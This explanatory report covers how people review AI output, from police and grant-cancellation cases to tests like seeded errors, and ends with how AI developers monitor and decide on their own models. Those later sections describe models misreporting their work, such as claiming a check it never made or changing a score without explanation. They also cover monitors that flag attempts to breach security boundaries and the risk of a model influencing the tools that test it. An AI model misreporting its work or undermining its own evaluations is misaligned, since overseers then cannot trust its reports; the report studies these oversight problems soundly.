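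Not all of the report's problems came from Copilot. The report also claimed that 5,000 Dutch officers had been deployed, but Dutch police told inspectors it was 1,200. Guildford later described the higher number as a "professional assumption". Cooke blames confirmation bias, meaning the force had formed a view of the Maccabi fans and accepted whatever supported it. The invented match was easy to accept for the same reason. Checking a fixture list would have corrected that error, but probably not the report's general slant.

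Britain's police watchdog, the Independent Office for Police Conduct, is now investigating five people. In its August update, IOPC (2026) names Guildford and describes four others, including the member of staff who allegedly ran the searches and the senior officer who played a lead role in compiling the report. Three of the five may face proceedings for gross misconduct, but these are still allegations, and the watchdog stresses that disciplinary proceedings may not follow. It also says the October 24 report "underpinned" the ban, which is hard to reconcile with Cooke's dates unless the watchdog means the decision to keep the ban.

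### The humanities grants

In April 2025 the United States government cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, worth over $100 million, partly on the basis of one-line answers from ChatGPT. Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, ruled against the government on May 7, 2026. This account comes from her ruling, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026). It is better established than the other two because she decided the case without a trial, on facts she considered undisputed.

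A grant normally goes through expert panels, staff recommendations and a national council before the endowment's chair makes the final decision. Chairs have followed the council over 90% of the time. They do so because they trust the earlier review, which distinguishes them from the programmers who approve 97% of requests. A high approval rate can be fine if people earlier in the process have read the material and were free to say no.

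The cancellations began with new executive orders that told agencies to end funding connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), among other subjects. The endowment's staff rated each grant made since January 2021 for its connection to those subjects. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, two men in their twenties from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House cost-cutting body, then took over. Neither had experience with grants or with judging work in the humanities. They read short project descriptions in a spreadsheet and never opened an application.

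When staff had rated a grant as unconnected to DEI, Fox pasted its description into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to start with yes or no and stay under 120 characters. He didn't define DEI, and he later testified that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes, with an explanation that only restated the topic and added "#DEI". It also answered yes for a study of China's persecution of the Uyghurs.

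Each answer was thus a one-line summary of a spreadsheet paragraph, which itself summarized an application that experts had read in full. The question's wording also made a yes more likely, since almost anything about people or culture relates "at all" to diversity. McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have supplied reasons because it inferred that Fox wanted them. That is speculation, and the wording of the question may be enough to explain it.

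Fox merged these answers with the staff's ratings and sent the lists to Michael McDonald, the endowment's acting chairman. McDonald saw the one-line rationales but didn't know ChatGPT had written them. He still noticed that some made no sense, and on April 1 he asked Fox to spare any grant whose rationale showed no DEI component. In the same email he conceded that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his request.

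They had also hurried him. Fox wrote on March 31 that they were "getting pressure from the top", but Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had not pressured them and that the message was a tactic to speed things up.

DOGE staff drafted the cancellation letters, typed McDonald's signature on them and sent them from addresses outside the endowment's system. McDonald had allowed them to use his name, but he hadn't chosen which grants to cancel. About 40 grants from the Biden years survived, mostly for archival projects such as the papers of George Washington.

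McMahon ruled that the cancellations violated the First Amendment and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. The government had argued that it was lawfully carrying out the president's priorities. None of her three grounds was the use of AI itself, and the cancellations would presumably have been unlawful even if Fox had written every rationale himself. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, the endowment has begun to restore the grants.

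DOGE replaced a working review within a month, so this isn't really a case of decay. A senior official could recall only a couple of cancelled grants in roughly twenty years. But the result was the same as when a review decays, because the person who signed hadn't made the decision. This was also hard to discover, because the 27 documents the government first gave the court as the complete record didn't mention ChatGPT or DOGE's part in the selection. Those facts emerged only after the judge ordered more disclosure, which produced about 3,700 further documents.

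### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. Blaming that person protects the system and the people who built or chose it.

McDonald was well placed to become one. The letters carried his signature and told scholars to email him with urgent questions. If nobody had sued, many of them would probably still believe that he had picked their grants. He is an imperfect example because he let DOGE use his name and could have refused, though he might have lost his job. The NaviHealth case managers fit the idea better, if STAT's reporting is right. They had to explain a discharge date to patients and families, and risked dismissal if they changed it much.

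The police employee who allegedly ran the Copilot searches fits the idea less well. That person could have checked a football result. Blame has also moved up the chain, as the watchdog is investigating people as senior as the former chief constable. The idea can become an excuse if people apply it to everyone who works with software, including those who had the time and means to check but didn't.

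In the manufacturer's case, the analyst is an obvious person to blame. Suppose one of her sixty daily summaries leaves out the cancellation clause and the customer walks away. A manager who wants a quick answer will find her name in the log, which shows that she released the summary at 11:52 but not that she had four minutes for it or who set that limit. It would be fairer to start with whoever decided she should handle sixty summaries a day. If that person had given her two hours and she had spent them on something else, she would be to blame.

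The chair can end up in the same position. If the board names her as accountable owner and then gives her the papers the night before the vote, she has the formal power to refuse but very little chance of knowing that she should. An owner who records her requests for time and documents, along with the names of those who refused them, at least makes it harder for others to blame her alone.

### Whether a human in the loop is false comfort

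Some people conclude that a human in the loop does more harm than good. Reviewers miss most errors, even in a study where they know they are being watched. Worse, their presence reassures everyone else. NaviHealth could describe its algorithm as a guide because people reviewed its forecasts before decisions were made about patients. The West Midlands police and crime commissioner, whose job is to hold the force to account, told MPs that "accountability and liability" lay with the Safety Advisory Group, which had relied on the police. If an organisation admitted that nobody had really checked, patients, scholars and football fans would know to ask more questions. A court may also refuse to treat a nominal review as a human decision.

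Anthropic has acted on part of this argument. It considers routine approval useless and has removed most permission requests from Claude Code's default setting. But it still recommends that people review the tool's actions themselves when the stakes are high, such as when the tool changes the systems that run a company's live products.

The usual reply is that the reviews were badly designed. No reviewer in the three cases had time, the source material and the power to refuse all at once. NaviHealth reportedly threatened people who disagreed. West Midlands Police left out the unit that checks intelligence. McDonald knew enough to object but had no power to stop the cancellations, while Fox could have stopped them but didn't know enough to object. These cases show how badly a poor review can go but are very little evidence of how a good one would work. Programmers reject 39% of plans but 3%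 of individual requests, which also suggests that the same people behave differently when asked a better question.

Blaming the design can become too easy, because anyone can do it after any failure. It is useful only when it comes with a promise made in advance that the company can test, such as "with two hours and the source file, our reviewers will find nine in ten wrong claims".

Checking also has to be practical. Checking all 40 claims in a summary takes two hours, so checking all 60 of the analyst's daily summaries would take 120 hours a day, or 15 people working eight-hour days. Hardly any company would pay for that. But a decision like the supplier purchase takes seven hours, so a chair with 12 high-tier decisions a year would spend 84 hours on them, which is a lot of her time but possible. The two sides may therefore disagree less than they seem to, since the critics are mostly right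 about the analyst and the defenders could well be right about the chair.

The manufacturer could give the analyst a workload that one person can handle. She can fully check two summaries a day in her four hours, and her manager should choose the two that matter most. She could also read one source file a week without a summary to maintain her skill. If she sends a summary back, the delay should count against the deal team's schedule, not her output. The software would release the other 58 summaries automatically, marked as unreviewed, so that the next person to use one knows nobody has checked it against its source.

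## Testing whether review still works

Someone still has to test the promise that reviewers will find nine in ten wrong claims. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on how companies deploy AI agents, treats the success rate of human review as something to measure or openly state as an assumption. Human review is often the main check on an AI system, so its success rate matters a great deal. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed AI systems in which 74% relied primarily on human evaluation.

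An internal auditor or company secretary can run five kinds of test. The cheapest takes minutes and the most demanding takes months.

### Logs and explanations

Document software usually records how long a reader had a file open and which pages she viewed. Suppose the analyst, who now has two hours to check each summary, spends a median of 25 minutes. At three minutes a claim, that is enough time to check at most about eight of the 40 claims. For the supplier purchase, the company secretary can compare the chair's log with her list of 120 source pages. If the chair never opened the customer contracts, she still has time to read them before the company signs.

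Short review times are better evidence of poor review than long ones are of careful review. A file can stay open through lunch, and people who know they are being timed will learn to leave it open. A chair who reads on paper also leaves no log. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write and test software, suggests comparing the median review time with the time available for each decision, which should be longer than a competent reviewer needs.

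Whether a reviewer opened the source is probably more informative than how long she took, because most wrong figures look fine until someone looks them up. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with an AI reviewer checking short briefs on three companies' quarterly results, some of which contained one wrong figure. The reviewer caught a third of the errors with one look-up in the companies' accounts and all of them with nine. The experiment provides no direct evidence about people, but a person who never opens the accounts has the same problem.

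The second test takes about 15 minutes. A few days after sign-off, the secretary asks the chair to explain the decision without the summary in front of her. The best questions have answers that appear only in the source file, such as how much notice the largest customer has to give. If the chair remembers that the notice period is 30 days and can say why she still wanted the supplier, she probably made the decision herself. If she can only say that the price was 12% below comparable deals, she is repeating the summary's first line.

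The secretary should also ask when the chair last refused a proposal and what happened next. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends checking whether reviewers could change outcomes. But a chair's explanations are easy to misjudge, because she can fluently defend a decision she never thought about and may forget the details of a careful one within a week.

### Why the override rate misleads

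The third test, the override rate, takes almost no effort because the software can count overrides. Suppose reviewers handled 200 decisions and overrode the AI summary in 10 of them, and a later check found that 10 of the 200 summaries were faulty. Both rates are 5%, but the reviewers could have caught every fault or none of them.

| | Reviewer overrides | Reviewer accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
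| Summary is faulty | Hits: 10 or 0 | Misses: 0 or 10 | 10 |
| Summary is sound | False alarms: 0 or 10 | Correct acceptances: 190 or 180 | 190 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

In each cell, the first number is for reviewers who caught every fault and the second is for reviewers who caught none. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* sorts airport screeners' decisions into the same four outcomes.

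The override rate uses only the bottom row, which is the same for both groups. To tell the groups apart, the auditor needs the catch rate (hits divided by faulty summaries), which is 100% for the first group and 0% for the second. She also needs the false-alarm rate (false alarms divided by sound summaries), which is 0% for the first and 5.3% for the second. She can't calculate either rate from an override log, because it doesn't record which summaries were faulty.

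An override rate of zero is more informative. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an operator who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero is not reviewing. That is too strict when the reviewer has seen only a few summaries. If 5% of summaries are faulty, there is a 36% chance that 20 summaries are all sound (0.95²⁰), in which case the reviewer would be right to accept them all. For 60 summaries, the chance is under 5%.

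High correction rates are ambiguous too. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British family doctors who use AI to write up consultations, 41% said they correct nearly all of the notes and 16% said they correct a tenth of them or fewer. The first group may have worse software or higher standards, or may dislike the software's style. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends combining correction rates with reviews of individual cases, because a high rate doesn't necessarily mean good oversight.

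The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) wants organisations to analyse how often and why reviewers accept or reject AI output. Its *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?* warns that if reviewers routinely agree with the output and cannot show that they genuinely assessed it, their decisions may count as solely automated. A company with a very low override rate therefore needs other evidence that its reviewers are assessing the output.

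### Deciding again from the source file

In the fourth test, someone decides a sample of cases again from the source files, without seeing the summaries or the first decisions. The sample has to include cases where the reviewer accepted the summary, because all the misses are among them. If 190 summaries were accepted and all 10 faulty ones are among them, a random sample of 20 accepted cases has about a 68% chance of including at least one faulty summary.

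The test takes fairly little work for the 300 job applications. A second manager reads 50 of the letters and decides whom to interview. Suppose she disagrees with the original decision in 12 cases, or 24%. Those 12 decisions weren't necessarily wrong, because two managers who both read the letters would also sometimes disagree. To measure how often, a third manager reads the same 50 letters. If he and the second manager disagree in seven cases (14%), the summaries may explain the other ten percentage points, though with only 50 letters a gap of that size could be chance. It is more useful to check each of the 12 disagreements for facts in the letter that the summary left out.

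Redoing the supplier purchase decision would take 24 hours of reading. A company with 12 high-tier decisions a year could redo one or two, and should choose them at random so that nobody knows in advance which ones. The ICO's *Human review*, part of the regulator's audit toolkit, asks organisations to document the sampling method, the sample size and the tolerable error rate in their test plan. Without an error limit set beforehand, people are tempted to explain away each disagreement as a special case.

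Sampling cannot replace the original review. The ICO's guidance requires meaningful human involvement in every decision if the organisation does not want the system to count as solely automated. If the first manager never assessed the applicants' letters, checking 50 applications properly does not give the other 250 applicants a meaningful review.

### False threats at airports

The fifth test is to plant errors. It solves the main problem with the override rate, because the organisation knows how many errors it planted and where. *One year later*, by Schwaninger and Wales, quotes a 1964 discussion of the idea that mentions radar monitors.

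Airports use a version called threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that many countries require it. When manufacturers were preparing systems for American airports, Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the software would record each screener's responses and that staff would download them every three months so aviation officials could judge how well security teams performed.

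Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million projected images that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years (*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*). The software added a fake threat to the X-ray images of 2.9% of bags, and the screeners knew it was monitoring them.

Scores reached a reliability of 0.7 after about 100 images per screener, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between screeners and the rest is chance. For scores with consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining, Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, which took 159 to 324 images depending on the period. More images were needed in later years because hit rates had risen towards 90% and the scores bunched together. Airports should therefore replace the images that nearly everyone spots.

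Buser and colleagues also compared the scores with about 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who did well on projected images were more likely to find the real items, so the scores measure a useful skill. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the projected images, which were apparently easier to spot.

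### Seeding errors in summaries

Suppose the company secretary plants one error in each of 20 summaries and the reviewers catch 12. The estimated catch rate is 60%. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true rates that fit this result:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 0.6, n is 20 and z is 1.96, which gives a 95% interval from about 39% to 78%. The reviewers might miss most errors or catch three in four, but the test gives good grounds to reject the promise that they find nine in ten.

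Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many errors. The last column assumes one seeded error a week, or one in ten of the summaries the analyst checks.

| Seeded errors | Caught | 95% interval | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 39% to 78% | 5 months |
| 50 | 30 | 46% to 72% | 1 year |
| 100 | 60 | 50% to 69% | 2 years |
| 400 | 240 | 55% to 65% | 8 years |

Few analysts stay in a job long enough to reach the 100 seeded errors in the last row. Ten reviewers with one seeded error a week each would reach 100 in ten weeks, but the result would describe the team's performance, not any one reviewer's. The chair makes 12 high-tier decisions a year, which is too few for a meaningful score. The secretary could instead prepare one practice case a year for her from an old purchase, with the names changed and a material clause missing from the summary.

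The catch rate also helps estimate how many real errors reviewers missed. If they found 30 real errors during the test and catch 60% of all errors, there were about 50 in total (30 ÷ 0.6) and they missed about 20. If the catch rate is anywhere from 39% to 78%, the total could be between 38 and 78.

That estimate assumes seeded errors are as hard to spot as real ones, but they are usually easier. The person who plants them tends to choose facts with one clear right answer, such as a date or a price. A changed figure may contradict another one on the same page. Reviewers who know about the test may also be more alert than usual. Errors that reviewers corrected in the past are more realistic, but they also tend to be easier to spot, since somebody caught them. Errors that were found only when someone decided the case again from the source file are better test material.

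The biggest mistake would be to plant only wrong claims. *One note in three* (2026) reviews audits of AI scribes, which write up doctors' conversations with patients, and finds that omissions made up between 54% and 86% of the errors. Suppose the 12 catches were 11 of the 14 wrong claims and one of the six omissions. If 70% of real errors are omissions, their expected catch rate is about 35% (0.3 × 11/14 + 0.7 × 1/6) instead of 60%. Six omissions are far too few for a precise figure, but even this rough correction changes what the company should conclude.

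AI reviewers have a similar weakness. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) offers a good template for planting errors. It grades each error as subtle, clear or blatant, and spreads them over several copies of a paper so that no copy contains suspiciously many. It also puts a clean copy of each paper through review to reveal false alarms. A company needs clean summaries too, because a reviewer who objects to everything would catch every planted error.

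Seeding may also keep reviewers alert. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) found that adding known targets with feedback reduced those misses. The participants were students looking for a letter T among Ls, a task very different from reading contracts. The benefit was mostly limited to targets that resembled the added ones, so a company that plants only wrong prices may do little to help its reviewers catch other errors.

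### Keeping seeded errors out of real decisions

A seeded error that reaches the committee could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Airports deal with this risk at the screening machine. When a screener flags a fake threat image, she has to examine the bag again without it. If she misses the image, she sees a message that she missed it, according to Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*.

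The company secretary can copy this arrangement by planting the error in a review copy and keeping the clean summary as the only version the software can release. After the analyst records her verdict, the software reveals the planted error, whether or not she found it, and she checks the passage again in the clean version. This second check matters because someone who has just found one error may stop searching. If the software fails or the secretary is ill, the summary stays blocked.

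Two people should keep the list of seeded errors, and nobody should plant one in a summary that someone needs within the hour. The decision record should also note the test. Otherwise, someone investigating the purchase years later could find a false statement in the file and assume the company had relied on it.

Buser and colleagues warn that airport screeners who see threats only when the projection system inserts fake ones may assume a bag is safe once they learn it contains no fake threat. Likewise, an analyst who flags a claim and learns that nobody planted it could conclude that the claim is correct, when she may have found a real error. Every flagged claim that wasn't planted therefore needs to be checked against the source.

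### Tests on people who review AI output

Researchers have still published few tests of this kind on people who review AI output. Anthropic's study of Claude Code testers was one. *EduPanel* (2026) describes another, in which experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos. The experts gave low agreement scores to 44% of the planted errors and to 10% of the correct assessments. They caught 51% of false positives but only 40% of false negatives, which more closely resemble omissions.

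At those rates, reviewers would object to about 23 of the 200 summaries but to only about four of the 10 faulty ones, so they could look vigilant while missing most of the errors. The experts also rarely acted on their doubts. They revised 21% of their own ratings when the AI assessment contained a planted error and 17% when it was correct. A test should therefore record both whether the reviewer noticed the problem and whether her decision changed.

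The mammogram experiment, in which radiologists' accuracy fell sharply when a supposed AI misled them, was also a seeded test. *Augmentation or erosion?* explains that the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and that 12 of the next 40 were wrong. A company that tests reviewers in their first week, before they have learned to trust the tool, may overestimate how well they will catch errors later.

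Regulators have begun to suggest similar tests. The ICO's toolkit includes the option of "mystery shopping", in which auditors deliberately supply misleading information. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes planting flaws in AI agents' work to test the people who review it at AI companies. It reports that nobody has yet run or published such a test there. The paper cites airport screening as well as American clinical laboratories, which must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside those of real patients or face sanctions.

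### When to withdraw the tool

The share of summaries that are faulty and get past review is the fault rate multiplied by the share of faults that reviewers miss. If 5% of summaries are faulty and reviewers catch 60% of those, faulty summaries that get through make up 2% of the total (5% × 40%). A company that tolerates at most 1% could raise the catch rate to 80% or halve the fault rate. If it can do neither, it should stop using the tool for that kind of decision.

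One serious error can be enough to justify action. For solely automated decisions, the ICO tells organisations to act immediately on "grave or frequent mistakes" and, if necessary, to suspend the system. Its toolkit also recommends a fall-back, such as manual review. For the supplier purchase, this fall-back requires people who can still read a 720-page file and enough time in the schedule for them to do it.

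In the table below, most of the thresholds rest on judgement, and a hospital would probably want stricter ones than a manufacturer.

| Warning sign | Threshold | Basis | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews are too short | Median is under half the time a full check takes | Judgement | Give each reviewer fewer summaries |
| The owner hasn't read the source | She opened none of her set pages | Judgement | Hold the decision until she has |
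| The owner can't explain the decision | She gives no reason beyond those in the summary | Judgement | Have a colleague go through the file before the company commits itself |
| Nobody overrides | No overrides in 60 decisions, at a known fault rate of 5% | Arithmetic: under 5% chance that all 60 were sound | Run a seeded-error test |
| Decisions differ when someone works from the source file | More than 2 in 20 differ because of a fault in the summary | Judgement | Change the instruction or the model, and check for omissions |
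| Reviewers miss seeded errors | The whole 95% interval is below 80%, as with 12 out of 20 | Arithmetic for the interval, judgement for the 80% | Allow more time, then test again |
| Seeded errors are too easy | Catch rate approaches 90% | Airport study | Replace the ones that nearly everyone finds |
| Too many faults get through | Over 1% of summaries, even after reviewers got more time | Judgement | Withdraw the tool for that kind of decision |
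| A grave fault gets through | One fault that would have changed a high-tier decision | Judgement, in line with the ICO's advice | Withdraw the tool at once, and restore it only after 60 sound test summaries in a row |

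## How AI developers decide on their own models

Companies that build AI models face the same problem when they decide whether to train a model further or release it. Someone has to judge, for example, whether the model could help a novice make a biological weapon or hack its way out of the systems meant to contain it. The evidence on a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, can include more than a million records of the model at work. No staff could read them all, so AI systems summarize much of the evidence, and the developer often built those systems too.

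### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for a model's abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and speeding up AI research itself. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The framework addresses harms of at least thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

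At OpenAI, the people who decide whether to release a model receive the evidence in two reports. The Capabilities Report compiles the model's test results and any observations that affect how to interpret them. The Safeguards Report lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protections against each, how well those protections work, the remaining risk, and the limits of the information. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews both reports. It can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose others. OpenAI's leadership then accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. OpenAI defines leadership as the chief executive or someone he designates, so one person is formally accountable for each decision.

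Like the investment committee with its decision paper, the advisers know mainly what the two reports include. They can order deeper research or ask outside experts for an opinion, but they have to suspect a gap before they ask about it.

OpenAI also keeps a kind of decision record. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, the company documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that justification. Those conditions serve the same purpose as "What would show I was wrong" on the chair's sign-off form. However, the framework names no individual as responsible for legal compliance, only OpenAI OpCo LLC in the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited in the EU. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that new laws increasingly treat such frameworks as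 a way for outsiders to hold developers to account, so the lack of a named individual may matter more over time.

OpenAI has changed its process since August 2026, when it promised to revise the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. The advisory group and the board committee remain part of the process, but the company's determinations now "may be reviewed" with the group. Under the 2025 version, the group received every covered model's Capabilities Report. OpenAI may only mean that the group doesn't need to see every minor stage review, but outsiders can't tell from that wording which decisions reach the group.

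It is also unclear how many people prepare the evidence. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains (cited in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If the newspaper is right, the advisers may have lost some of the people best able to tell them what a report leaves out.

### The Astra decision

The framework had its first serious test in August 2026. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and internal tests from the previous few days. For a model at that level, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical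 standard.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. The pause covered the latest models that OpenAI intended to deploy. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run and stopped many tasks involving Astra, though some training and testing of Astra continued under stricter security. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety concerns. Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails* reports that the largest run restarted on August 28. OpenAI formally designated Astra as Critical on September 1 in *Path to Astra*.

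A critic could say that the framework required a halt and OpenAI only slowed down. OpenAI could answer that the halt lasts only until it has specified the safeguards, and that it then specified them. The framework allows both readings because OpenAI writes the standard, judges its own compliance, and decides when to resume.

The published account also doesn't make clear who was responsible. The post of August 18 lists "OpenAI" as its author and attributes every decision to "we". Readers can't tell who proposed the pause, what the advisory group recommended, or whether anyone disagreed. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, argues that the nonprofit at the top of OpenAI must answer for such decisions, including how quickly to resume training. The group sees early signs of too little oversight, but it relies on public information and would have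 no way to know if the board committee had asked hard questions in private.

### Anthropic's policy and the trust

Anthropic bases its decisions on its Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it publishes two kinds of document. A Risk Report covers the threats posed by all of Anthropic's models together and the protections against them. A system card accompanies each new model and explains how that model changes the latest Risk Report. Building on the earlier report avoids much repeated work, but an error in it can carry over into the new assessment. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 rates the model's overall alignment risk (roughly, the danger that it acts against its developer's intentions) as very low, partly because Anthropic had already judged a more capable model, Claude Fable 5, to pose very low risk.

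Earlier versions of the policy left the final decision on capability thresholds to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, took over the latter post in October 2024. Anthropic (2026) records the later changes, up to version 3.3, which took effect on May 26, 2026. Version 3.1 makes clear that Anthropic may pause development whenever it sees fit, even if the policy doesn't require a pause.

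Version 3.2 strengthened the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body whose members hold no stake in Anthropic and elect part of its board. The trust can now request an external review of a Risk Report, it approves Anthropic's choice of external reviewers, and Anthropic must brief it regularly. None of these powers lets the trust stop a release, but they let it have someone else examine the evidence, which Star's directors did not do. But the trust will presumably rely on Anthropic's own briefings when deciding whether to request a review.

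These arrangements matter more when test results are unclear, because the release then depends on the judgement of the person in charge and on how somebody summarised the evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research, but admitted that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

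The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relies on safety cases, which are detailed written arguments that a model's risks are manageable. The company reviews a safety case before it releases a model that has reached a "critical capability level". The September 2025 version extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. A safety case is easier to challenge than a list of test scores because it has to state its reasoning, but it is still a summary of a much larger file.

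### What AI condenses before a release

The Opus 5 system card describes in unusual detail how AI systems process the evidence. Anthropic also had people report on the model from everyday use and examined its internal workings, but much of the reading was automated.

| Evidence | What AI systems did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Records of training | Summarised about 1.5 million episodes and read about 400 transcripts in full | Reviewed summaries and examined noteworthy claims |
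| Simulated scenarios | Ran about 3,200 test sessions and scored the model's behaviour | Wrote most of the roughly 1,600 scenarios |
| Draft of the alignment assessment | Compared it with internal discussions | Responded to the criticism |

An episode is one attempt at a training task, and its transcript records what the model wrote and did. For the first row, Anthropic used recursive summarisation, in which software summarises transcripts and then summarises the summaries. Anthropic ran the tools on Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, to look for behaviour that was either common or rare but notable. Without AI summaries, Anthropic could have looked at only a tiny sample, because reading 1.5 million transcripts at ten minutes each would take a person 250,000 hours, or about 125 years of full-time work.

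The method did find problems. In one episode, Opus 5 privately guessed the answer to a visual puzzle, then told the user it had checked how the diagonals met at the edges. In another, it repeatedly settled on a score of 0.85 in its reasoning, then reported 0.82 without explanation. The company's decision to publish these examples strongly suggests that it did not want only flattering summaries.

Recursive summarisation probably finds patterns more reliably than single incidents. Suppose 150 of the 1.5 million transcripts show the same dangerous behaviour, and each of two rounds of summarising has an 80% chance of keeping any mention of it. Each mention then has a 64% chance of surviving both rounds. If the misses are independent, at least one of the 150 mentions will almost certainly survive. But if Opus 4.8 doesn't recognise the behaviour as odd, it will drop all 150. The 400 transcripts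 that Claude models read in full would be little help, because a random sample of that size has about a 4% chance of including any of the 150.

Anthropic reports that it automatically screened 15% of its reinforcement-learning transcripts. The tools apparently did not screen the other 85%. This gap is larger than any that summarising creates, though a random 15% sample would still reveal most common problems.

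The system card for Opus 4.6 disclosed a different problem. Under time pressure, Anthropic had used the model to debug the tools that tested it. Anthropic recognised that a misaligned model could in this way influence the tools meant to measure its abilities. The repairs may have been good, but someone else needs to check them before relying on the test results. The training review for Opus 5 was safer in this respect because Opus 4.8 was summarising a different model's behaviour.

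OpenAI uses AI to condense evidence while it is still training a model. In the system it described in August, simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or part of a word). They pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any visible reasoning. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI says the system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

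The teams then have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Unlike the analyst with sixty summaries a day, they must do more work to let the activity continue than to pause it. That should make them much less likely to approve by habit, unless false alarms become so frequent that people start dismissing them. The rule doesn't help with behaviour that the detectors never flag.

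### Mythos 5 reviews the draft

Shortly before the release of Opus 5, Anthropic asked another of its models, Claude Mythos 5, to review a near-final draft of the alignment assessment. Mythos 5 had access to many of the company's internal Slack channels, which held the vast majority of the staff's discussion of the assessment. It could also direct other AI agents to investigate particular questions.

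Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to compare the draft with the internal discussions and judge whether the draft contained material misrepresentations, left out important concerns or had other important shortcomings. It wanted comments on substance, not typos. It preferred openness, except where that would mean disclosing commercial secrets, drawing attention to ways of misusing the model, or publishing claims it couldn't support. Anthropic also asked for a short opinion that it could publish. Mythos 5 was told in a separate note to avoid anchoring on earlier reviews of this kind.

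This is a fairly good instruction. It asks directly about omissions and gives the reviewer something close to the source file. Anthropic also printed most of it, whereas the Home Office has refused to publish the instruction behind its asylum summaries. But Mythos 5 saw the finished draft from the start, which may have made it more likely to agree, as happened with the AI system in the trial with doctors. It could instead have listed the main concerns from the Slack channels before opening the draft.

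Mythos 5 judged the draft honest and often self-critical, and found no misrepresentation in the claims it checked. It reported two main shortfalls:

- The draft did not discuss how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other AI agents. Internal reports and early measurements suggested that it can pass their claims on to users without verifying them.
- The section on trial use understated internal measurements of how often Opus 5 made confident claims and later retracted them.

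It also found some inconsistencies, for instance in how the draft referred to different versions of the model.

Anthropic called the review "broadly reasonable". It plans to analyse how models work with other agents in future assessments and to develop new measures of overconfidence, so the first gap remained when Opus 5 came out. On the second gap, the first complaint listed from internal users in the published section on informal reports is about unsupported claims followed by "theatrical retractions", but the section gives no frequency for them.

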